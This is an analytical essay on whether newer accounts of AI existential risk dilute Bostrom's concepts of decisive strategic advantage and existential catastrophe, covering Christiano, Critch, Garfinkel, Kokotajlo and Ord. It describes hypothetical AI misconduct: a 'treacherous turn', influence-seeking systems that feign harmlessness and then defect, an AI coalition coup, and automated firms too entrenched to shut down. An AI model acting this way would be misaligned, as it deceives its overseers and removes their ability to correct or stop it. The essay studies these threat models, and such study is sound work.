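# Do wider framings of AI risk dilute the concept of AI catastrophe?

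## The original definitions of decisive strategic advantage and existential catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced much of the vocabulary for discussing it, first in papers of the early 2000s and then in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. The book's best-known argument is about a single AI, or the project that builds it, becoming so much more capable than everyone else that it can take over the world.

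Other writers have since described catastrophes in which nobody takes over. In these accounts, people lose control little by little, many small disruptions weaken society until it collapses, or AI gradually replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. Critics object that this stretches the word "catastrophe" to cover an ordinary loss of relative influence, meaning a group's share of total power or resources rather than how well off or capable its members are. They also suspect that the concept was widened because its narrower version had run into problems. Judging these objections requires two concepts from the older literature that are easy to confuse.

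### Decisive strategic advantage

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is, in Bostrom's words, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The advantage is relative to the competition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

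In Bostrom's book, whether anyone would gain such a lead from AI depends on how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the usual gap between rivals. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, he put the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at between one and sixty months. Two projects will hardly ever make the transition at the same time if it takes days, but several probably will if it takes decades. The cases in between could go either way. In one of Bostrom's examples, the transition takes a year and the leading project starts six months ahead. Suppose progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and the rest takes only three months. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's progress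 speeds up, so its modest lead becomes decisive.

A soft takeoff is a transition to advanced AI that is fast by historical standards but continuous, without a sudden jump by one project. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo likened it to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A multipolar scenario is a future in which many AIs, firms or states hold power and none dominates. A soft takeoff makes such a scenario more likely but does not guarantee it.

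Kokotajlo noted that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over, or might try and fail through bad luck. Bostrom compares this position to that of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Some people at the time, including Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep the monopoly. Others wanted to trade the monopoly for a strong international government. Neither happened. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the second plan failed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote the Soviet bloc on the Security Council.

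It is not clear that the United States had the advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one reader objected that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941–42, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. If historians can dispute whether a country had such an advantage decades later, observers of an AI project could well miss one at the time.

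Bostrom expected an AI to show less restraint than a government in exploiting such a lead. Dialogue Review reports his view that many of the things that hold people back, such as reluctance to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, would not apply to an artificial system. He called the likely result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny or a dominant AI, but it could also be a democracy, so using a decisive advantage need not end badly.

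### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom had defined existential risk earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom counted both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

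Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), describing an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under both definitions, extinction is the most obvious case but not the only one. Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes four classes of existential risk using the idea of technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has gained nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it feasibly could. The examples below come from his 2002 paper, which had a similar scheme with more colourful names.

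| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Someone releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild, because it has already used the easily reached coal, oil and minerals |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair | A superintelligence with faulty goals takes over and realises a tiny part of what was possible |
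| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good | A flourishing spacefaring civilisation meets hostile aliens with better technology |

Only the third example involves a takeover by an AI, though the same paper also lists a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction. In Bostrom's illustration of this cause, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person.

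The concept of existential catastrophe was imprecise from the start. Whether a surviving civilisation has lost a drastic part of its potential depends on what is desirable, and Bostrom admitted that nobody can say which futures belong in the class he later called flawed realisation without settling that first. In his own example, if a good future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then a smooth transition to it that came eighty years late would count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left the problem unresolved. Anyone who accuses later writers of lowering the threshold for catastrophe therefore has to take into account that it was never exactly fixed.

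### A route and an outcome

Decisive strategic advantage is a position that an actor holds, and the argument about AI treats it as a route to disaster, while existential catastrophe is an outcome defined without reference to its cause. Either can occur without the other. The United States may have held a decisive advantage in 1946, and no catastrophe followed. A pandemic could end humanity without anyone holding such an advantage. According to the EA Forum, dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since domination may require being safe from every existing or future attack. Two rivals could therefore cause extinction even if neither could have dominated the world.

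An account of AI risk can therefore drop the requirement that an AI gain a decisive strategic advantage without changing how bad an outcome must be to count as an existential catastrophe.

In the original argument, though, the takeover route explained why the damage would be permanent. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) emphasised that a singleton has no outside competitors. If its goals are bad, nobody is left to undo the result. That explanation fails without a dominant power, because in a world of many firms, states and AIs, somebody can usually resist, and bad arrangements are sometimes reversed. A writer who describes a catastrophe without a takeover therefore needs to give another reason to think that recovery would be impossible.

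### Bostrom on catastrophe without a dominant power

Bostrom had tried to give such a reason long before *Superintelligence*. The 2004 paper, a draft of which was circulating in May 2001, describes a world that ends slowly through competition, without a villain or a coup. Bostrom supposes that people can upload their minds, running them as software that can be copied. Uploads that want to compete start buying skills such as arithmetic and language from different suppliers, and eventually they outsource even decisions about their own lives. Those that prefer to do things for themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society of specialised modules, none of them conscious, with nobody to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious, but endless drudgery has crowded out love, play, art and friendship.

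Part of the paper bears on the later dispute about relative influence. Bostrom called beings who keep consciousness and worthwhile pursuits "eudaemonic agents" and distinguished two ways they could lose to more efficient competitors. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking. He thought the second outcome would also be a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

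Three sections later, however, Bostrom allowed that competitors who reduce the eudaemonic agents' share could be beneficial on balance if they also increased the total, as non-sentient robots that own property might. The earlier passage seems to treat a falling share as a catastrophe, as critics complain, only when it is read alone. For example, if a group's share of resources falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent while the total grows twentyfold, the group has twice what it started with. Whether it has lost anything depends on what it would have had without the competitors. It has gained if its resources would have stayed the same, but it has lost nine-tenths of its potential if it would eventually have had the whole twentyfold increase to itself. So the two passages are consistent. In both, the harm is the forgone resources, and the shrinking share is at most a sign of it. Measuring that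 harm is difficult because it requires an estimate of a future that never happened.

In this early work, Bostrom presented the singleton as the solution. He argued that only a power without rivals could stop the process, because any smaller power that gave up productivity to protect its eudaemonic members would fall behind others that did not. In *Superintelligence*, the singleton is mainly a danger, because a misaligned AI could set one up once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom therefore had reasons both to want a singleton and to fear one.

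The book's eleventh chapter returned to the multipolar case. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, summarises the first part. If cheap machine substitutes for human workers were introduced quickly, with little regulation and well-protected property rights, wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Capital would earn all of the income, making its owners very rich. If each new digital mind drew on a common pool of resources, the population of digital minds would probably grow until resources ran short. The same post quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected machines to go on complementing human work, so the forecast was disputed from the start. The forecast is also not, as it stands, one of existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential could survive a future in which wages collapse and owners of capital support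 everyone else, though such a future may be unjust or precarious.

This record suggests that slow, many-sided catastrophes were part of the concept of existential catastrophe before anyone had reason to retreat to them. The 2002 paper has a class called "whimpers", in which a civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until what we value is gone or nearly gone. The first whimper Bostrom discussed was erosion by evolutionary competition, which he thought had a significant probability and deserved weight in long-term planning.

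Bostrom's early scenarios involve uploads and a far more advanced civilisation. He used them to challenge confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, and said he was not predicting them. They differ considerably from the claim that AI products now on sale could start such a decline. *Superintelligence 17* remarks on how little space Bostrom's book gave to multipolar outcomes, and names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the view that they are more likely. The emphasis therefore did shift after 2014, even though the idea was old.

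### What the charge of dilution claims

Diluting a concept means widening it until it covers cases that lack what made the original cases serious. People who say that newer accounts of AI risk do this may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that the newer accounts admit more routes to catastrophe. That is true, but it doesn't dilute the concept. It does affect risk estimates, because a forecaster who counts more routes will usually give catastrophe a higher probability. A rise in the estimate could therefore mean that the world has become more dangerous or that the forecaster has started counting routes that earlier estimates left out.

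Critics may mean instead that the newer accounts count milder outcomes as catastrophes. That charge would be serious, because permanent and drastic loss is what justifies treating these risks differently from recessions or lost wars. Bostrom's definitions let us check it case by case. An outcome falls short of the original standard, however unwelcome, if humanity could recover from it, or if humanity has a smaller share of a much larger total and is no worse off than it would otherwise have been.

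Or they may mean that the newer claims are harder to refute. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. If several rivals reached superintelligence side by side and none pulled far ahead, that would refute the claim that catastrophe will come only through one project's sudden lead, but not the claim that it could also come slowly and from many directions. This problem can arise even when the definition of catastrophe stays as strict as before, and it already applied to the existential risks Bostrom called "whimpers". He warned in 2002 that such a process might take a long time to play out yet become impossible to stop soon after it began, so on his account it could be under way during decades of apparently normal life.

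## 2019 to 2021: catastrophe without a single dominant AI

### What the sudden jump did for the argument

By 2019 many researchers doubted that one AI project would leap ahead of the rest of the world. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how much of the older case depended on such a leap. He found three features in the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom located the danger in the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI's goals match what people want. He also assumed a discontinuity, a sudden jump in what a single AI system can do, and concluded that an existential catastrophe is likely.

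According to Adamczewski, the discontinuity supported several other claims in the book: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and that an AI would probably make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once they can no longer stop it. Without a jump, less capable systems would presumably get caught trying to deceive people first, and their makers could learn from those attempts.

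Bostrom's argument may not have required a discontinuity, since his example of a year-long transition involves no single leap. But it did require the transition to be quick compared with the gap between rivals, and people had begun to doubt that too.

Later writers dropped different parts of the argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Katja Grace dropped the discontinuity but still attributed the danger to unsolved alignment. They argued that if companies deploy advanced AIs throughout the economy before anyone solves the alignment problem, human values will gradually lose influence over the future. Others also dropped alignment and pointed to misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski thought these other risks were rarely existential in scale. He also observed that Christiano and Grace seemed agnostic about whether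 to call the harms they described an "existential risk".

That observation complicates the charge of dilution, because writers who leave open whether a label applies have not stretched it, though their readers may have. Leaving the question open also made the case for prioritizing AI over other problems incomplete, since people had justified that priority by saying that the outcome would be existential. Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019 and published it unrevised in May, so it describes Christiano's position as he understood it before Christiano gave his fullest account in March.

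A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the most capable agent is ahead of the next most capable, whereas the newer argument depends on how far AIs are ahead of humans. These two gaps can change independently. Suppose ten companies run AI systems of almost equal ability, and all ten systems improve every year. None pulls away from the others, so none gains a decisive advantage, yet the gap between the systems and the people who nominally run them keeps growing. The objection that competition will prevent any one project from getting too far ahead therefore answers Bostrom's argument but not Christiano's.

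The newer argument, however, requires misalignment to be widespread. One misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe if it can dominate the world, but if no AI can, a few misaligned systems among many well-behaved ones are a nuisance, and people can use the good systems to police the bad. The argument also needs an explanation for why nobody fixed the problem while the systems were still weak. The same commenter suggested that early misalignment might be obvious but still hard to correct, and that companies would keep using the systems because they were "aligned enough" to be useful at that level of ability.

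### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that the stereotype of AI catastrophe is a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought failure would probably look different, and he sketched two endings, a whimper and a bang.

The whimper comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't do this, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes measurable targets much easier to hit, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. In this scenario, police forces bring down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by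 manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors get richer on paper, while their advisers fool them into thinking that their money is having an effect.

For a while, people notice this and improve the measures. Eventually that work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they automate it too, and the automated process pursues some easily measured target of its own. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, and Christiano expected legitimate disagreement about whether the purposes AI systems were in effect pursuing were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. There might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, which is partly why critics in 2025 would call such claims unfalsifiable.

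It is unclear whether this ending is an existential catastrophe. Humanity survives and even spreads through the stars, but present human values are one rather weak force among many. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer depends on how much of a good future humanity forgoes by losing relative influence. Humanity would forgo nearly all of it if the stronger forces filled the galaxy with worthless activity, but the loss could be modest if they partly shared human values or left people plenty of room.

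Christiano's estimate of the stakes fits either reading. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he said that failing to align AI makes the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation. He added that he had made the number up, and that it would be higher if AI came soon. An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so 10 per cent could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing all of the future's value, which would be a textbook existential risk, or the certain loss of a tenth of it, which would be permanent but hardly drastic.

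Christiano explained more clearly why the change would be permanent in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He compared handing work over to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. Afterwards, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the workforce could easily stop anyone who tried to dismiss it. Almost everyone active in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose going back. This explains why nobody could undo the damage in the whimper scenario, as the singleton did in Bostrom's early argument. The explanation holds only if the AIs are mostly on the same side. If a large part of the workforce stayed loyal to the people who had employed it, going back would be a political struggle that either side might win.

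The bang comes from AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by searching through enormous numbers of ways a system could behave and keeping those that score well. An influence-seeking system will score well too, because performing well helps it get deployed. Christiano said he did not know how often such systems would turn up. While human institutions are strong, these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. There are occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, but society keeps automating until it could no longer recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, because they have more to gain from controlling what comes next.

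This ending fits the definition much better. In Christiano's view, it differs from an ordinary accident or war because it leaves people with sophisticated influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of. A total and permanent loss of control to systems with aims unlike ours would count at least as what Bostrom called flawed realisation, although Christiano did not say that everyone would die. He thought this loss of control could also happen without bloodshed. Military leaders might find one day that an order had no effect, and that their attempts to respond had no effect either.

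The bang is also closer to the old argument than it first appears. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo described his version as a coup, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and put themselves in charge. A coalition that can do this effectively has a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano's scenario still included a takeover, though it no longer required a single project with a long lead. He also said that none of his concerns were new, and that if progress were fast enough he would expect the same problems to occur inside one laboratory, much as in the stereotype.

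### Critch's extinction stories

Every story in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) ends in human extinction, and no single person, company or AI is responsible.

His main story is about a network of companies called the Production Web. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and firms that automate less than their competitors fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from outside the network. They sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it almost impossible to bring a legal case against them because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the firms' facilities are too well defended, and people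 depend on them too much, to be shut down. The firms then gradually use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retold the story with the steps rearranged. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules boom while stricter ones fall behind. In a fast version, which takes a couple of years, trading programs win over the public by building free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that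 person catches up. If a catastrophe worked like this, correcting or shutting down one AI system would not prevent it.

In these stories, people grow steadily richer while their share of control shrinks. For Critch, this loss of relative influence matters because it leaves people unable to protect the air and water they need, but he does not treat the loss itself as the catastrophe.

The Production Web story is weakest where the firms stop serving people and start killing them. A firm whose AI does what its shareholders want could also automate completely, trade within the same network and produce about as efficiently as its competitors. It would have no reason to make the planet uninhabitable for its owners. Competition explains why firms automate, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would all become indifferent to human survival. Critch's explanation is that the firms' true objectives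 are opaque products of training. That is a failure of alignment, so the Production Web depends on much the same premise as Christiano's stories. It could do without that premise only if looking after people made firms so much less efficient that competition would eliminate the ones that tried.

Another of Critch's stories, Flash War, does not have this weakness. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each prepares to annihilate the other if its system reports an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Requiring a person to approve the retaliation doesn't help if the system has misinformed that person. This is an existential catastrophe by any definition, but deterrence is as much a cause as AI. The discussion of Adamczewski's essay contains a similar complaint, that nobody had shown why arguments from misuse and war applied to AI in particular and not to any other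 important technology.

### Garfinkel's doubts about both sets of arguments

Ben Garfinkel worked at the same institute as Adamczewski, who credited him with many of the ideas in his essay. Their criticisms should therefore count as one line of criticism, not two independent ones. Garfinkel gave his own account in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

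He complained that the older arguments relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. He also doubted that a single system would make the enormous leap in ability that those arguments often involved. He saw progress so far as a gradual increase in the number of tasks AI could do. If that pattern continued, the first system able to do everything a person can do would arrive in a world already full of systems better than people at most things.

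Garfinkel found this hopeful because, if change is gradual, people can see problems coming and build institutions to deal with them. He conceded that climate change shows this is no guarantee, but thought it much better to know how the climate will change over several decades than to wake up one morning and find it different. He also thought safety problems would appear in mild forms first. By the time AI systems were running large parts of the economy, people would probably have noticed any fundamental flaw, because less important systems would already have failed in ways that did not destroy the world.

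A commenter on Adamczewski's essay had argued against such optimism. Accidents might get worse for years or even decades while researchers failed to solve the problem or could not resist tinkering with more powerful and less safe designs. Each accident would start a bitter political argument. Some countries might ban the research and others might speed it up, on the theory that smarter systems would help with alignment, until one accident was too big to recover from. The commenter was confident that a transition lasting 200 years would be slow enough to avoid this, but was less sure the faster the transition. Christiano also worried that if people dealt well with all the small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

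One of Garfinkel's criticisms applies to the newer arguments as much as to the older ones. Writers on AI risk often reason that most possible goals would lead a capable AI to do something harmful, so we should expect a harmful AI. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane. The outcome depends on how the design process selects among the possibilities. Christiano uses the kind of reasoning Garfinkel criticises when he suggests that influence-seeking may be common because so many goals lead to it, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He also gives a reason for doubt that resembles Garfinkel's. Training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any system is clever enough to gain from pretending to do so.

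Garfinkel found the newer arguments more plausible but thin. He said that many of them came down to a couple of recent blog posts, and that he would not want to move millions of dollars and many people's careers on that basis. Adamczewski had also found them less detailed than Bostrom's. Neither recommended abandoning the subject. Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance were among the best things to work on, partly because so few people were working on them.

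### Whether the change in arguments is evidence against the conclusion

If people keep a conclusion but replace the reasons for it, an outsider may suspect that they were attached to the conclusion all along. Researchers argued about this suspicion on the forums where most of these essays appeared. One, who thought the field's arguments had shifted a good deal over the decade, offered three possible explanations: the founders had changed their minds; newcomers had joined because of the original arguments, come to disagree with them and worked out their own; or the founders had believed much the same things throughout, and only the emphasis had changed. He thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

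The reply was that every field shows some turnover of this kind, so turnover counts against a field only when it exceeds what one would expect if the problem were real. The first researcher answered that he had found more turnover than he once thought there was. This lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good" and made him slightly less confident in the conclusion.

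Both were reasoning about the same ratio, which compares how likely the shift would be if the danger were imaginary with how likely it would be if the danger were real. The shift is evidence against the danger to the extent that the first probability is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shift had an 80 per cent chance of happening if the danger were imaginary and a 60 per cent chance if it were real. Someone who began by giving the danger a 50 per cent chance of being real should then lower that to about 43 per cent. To lower it much further, a critic would have to show that a field studying a real danger would rarely change its arguments, which is hard to believe of any young field.

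A blunter version of the suspicion was that if the old arguments had been sound, the new ones should have refined them, and some looked entirely new. But discovering another way for something to go wrong does not rule out the earlier ones. The field's membership may also have changed more than its members' views. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* pointed out that some people surely worried about bad actors misusing AI in 2010, and that by 2019 the field counted them as members.

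The doubts about the discontinuity seem to reflect a real change of mind, at least across the field, since Christiano rejected the older picture outright. The idea of a slow catastrophe seems more like a change of emphasis, because Bostrom had already described one in his 2002 paper and Critch cited several predecessors. One was the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 account of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops serving them.

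People could also worry about a sudden jump without thinking it likely. In the discussion of Adamczewski's essay, one reader had the impression that many people motivated by the older arguments put the chance of a discontinuity below 50 per cent but still thought it worth preparing for. Such people could accept most of Garfinkel's doubts without giving up their reasons for worrying.

### Kokotajlo's attempt to keep the older concept

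Christiano, Adamczewski and Garfinkel treated gradual progress as a reason to doubt that one project would dominate. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, but argued that there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

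Kokotajlo argued by analogy with military history. He borrowed chess's Elo rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about nine times out of ten, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had a lead of that size over the world of 1910. Warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and their replacements did not last much longer. He concluded that at several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If history runs 10 times as fast, a 30-year lead shrinks to 3 years, and at 100 times as fast it shrinks to about four months. Leads of that length are common in technology.

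No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo attributed this to leaks. England tried to keep its inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. An AI company is smaller than a national economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years rather than decades. He expected research to speed up much more than spying, because humans would still do the spying through human institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took another four years to build its own bomb. He also thought that rivals uniting against the leader would find it harder to share AI research than to organise an embargo, and that a coalition that succeeded would in effect be another project with a chance at dominance.

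Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies living on money from investors or governments and using everyone else's published research while keeping their own secret. In his scenario, the front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they equal only 5 to 50 years. They reach his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

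If Kokotajlo had been right, Bostrom's concepts would have covered gradual progress as well as sudden jumps, and people who worried about a takeover could have kept their definition and changed only the timetable. But he found a more serious mistake than the arithmetic, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

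Suppose everyone discovers 30 ideas a year and the leading project is 90 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. On Kokotajlo's historical analogy, it would need a 30-year lead, or 900 ideas, to dominate. If research speeds up tenfold, to 300 ideas a year, the project needs only a three-year lead, but that is still 900 ideas, and its 90 ideas are now a lead of less than four months. It is as far from dominance as before. It can close the gap only by hoarding many more ideas than its rivals do, and if nine-tenths of its new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those too. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely AI progress is spread among projects, the stronger the automatic tendency against a decisive advantage.

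Kokotajlo did not think that this ruled out a decisive advantage. He thought a single company might do 30 per cent of the research that mattered, and that this would probably be enough. The company might also gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it, perhaps after its own AIs had taken over the company. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead of others to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. By the time Kokotajlo wrote the review, however, he no longer stood by his original argument and was thinking less about decisive advantages than about points of no return.

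## 2020 to 2021: the point of no return

### Kokotajlo's proposal

Kokotajlo had introduced the point of no return in October 2020, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He defined it as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thought it might come years before the events forecasters usually try to date, such as the deployment of a superhuman AI or the first doubling of the world economy in four years.

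Kokotajlo wanted the concept for career planning. If advanced AI is coming soon, a plan that takes many years to work is a bad one, because AI may take over before the plan does any good. He accepted this reasoning but thought people were using the wrong deadline. They were using AI takeover in the obvious sense, when AI holds firm political control, orders people about and monopolises violence. It may be too late to change the outcome years before that.

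Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but people could oppose them only with another unaligned AI. In the second, weak and narrow AIs spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is not very capable, except at persuasion, but propaganda has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

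Kokotajlo later distinguished points of no return that AI causes from those with other causes. A nuclear war or a pandemic, for example, could also end people's ability to do anything about AI. He thought that someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both kinds, but that forecasts of AI progress should be about the ones AI causes.

In his 2021 review of the soft-takeoff argument, Kokotajlo said he would now reframe "taking over the world" in terms of points of no return. This shifts the focus from the strength of the leading actor, which determines whether it has a decisive strategic advantage, to what other people can still do. A company with a decisive advantage might still listen to outside critics, who could then do a great deal to reduce the risk. Kokotajlo also thought it could already be too late once weak AI systems had spread through the economy, even if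 no single AI dominated.

The new concept is also harder to measure. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader suggested that an AI controlling more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the rest by force, which would set an upper limit on the lead it needs. The point of no return would presumably come earlier, but the reader could not say how much earlier. Kokotajlo had no good measure either. He proposed listing the skills that might bring about a point of no return if some faction, or AIs in general, had enough of them, and then looking for a way to measure each skill.

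### Whose influence, and how much of it

Kokotajlo's post gives different conditions for the point of no return in its opening and its conclusion. He begins with people losing the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He ends with the date when it is too late to change direction, which he also describes as when "we have significantly less influence" over the future than before. Having less influence is a weaker condition. Suppose a group could once have cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and can now cut it by 4. It has significantly less influence than before, but it can still reduce the risk significantly, because 4 points is a lot when the danger is human extinction.

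Success could also satisfy the weaker condition. If governments took the danger seriously and hired thousands of people to work on it, the world would become safer, but the small community that worried about it in 2020 would have much less relative influence over what happened next.

In the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo gave a stricter version, in which the point of no return comes when what little influence people have left "mostly dries up". It seems fair to read the post that way. He said he was measuring the loss against the influence people have now, so the date depends on when they ask. Suppose "mostly" means nine-tenths. People who can cut the risk by 10 percentage points today will say that the point comes when they can cut it by only 1. If they ask again on that day, they will say that it comes when they can cut it by only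 a tenth of a point, which is still in the future.

It also matters who "we" are. At the end of the example about persuasion, Kokotajlo adds that the community of risk reducers may itself have fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth. He may have meant that AI propaganda would cause this, but a quarrel about money could have the same effect. Either way, one group would have stopped being useful, and how serious that loss is depends on whether others, such as governments or the companies' own researchers, could do its work.

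During the forum's annual review of posts, one reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The reader asked when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground. The answer depends on what people have to stop it with. A dropped ball gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can hold a ball moving at 19.6 metres per second has to catch it within two seconds, and a net that can hold one moving twice as fast has to catch it within four. Since the strength of the net determines the deadline, it would be odd to use the deadline to decide how strong a net to buy.

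Career planning can be circular in the same way, because people use the date to decide which plans are worth starting, and their decisions partly determine the date. For example, if many of them train for work in government, a political solution may remain possible for longer.

Kokotajlo agreed with the reader's point about interventions, and replied that he had defined the date relative to a "we" with some current influence. The reader still doubted that influence would ever run out at an identifiable moment, and argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the chance to prevent disaster had already gone. Some of it was lost when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that his definition ignores influence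 people have already lost. Another participant pointed out that there is basically no point of no return if "could" is taken in its loosest sense, because somebody could always type out the code of a safe AI.

Kokotajlo had allowed for part of this objection. His post says that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun already. The reader thought gradual loss was the normal case and complained that he had treated it as an afterthought.

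### Ord's time of action

Kokotajlo said that Ord had already expressed basically the same idea, and quoted *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of losing its potential this century. Ord explained that the estimate covers cases such as climate change, where people might pass the point of no return long before the worst effects arrive. He recommended focusing on when people can still act rather than when the event occurs.

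With an asteroid, the critical time is the last moment when launching a deflection programme or starting to stockpile food would be enough. Ord said that on his definition, the existential catastrophe happens then, because humanity loses its potential at that point, even though people die later. The definition therefore affects any estimate of the risk by a given date. If humanity missed its last chance in 2095 and civilisation collapsed in 2150, Ord would date the catastrophe to this century.

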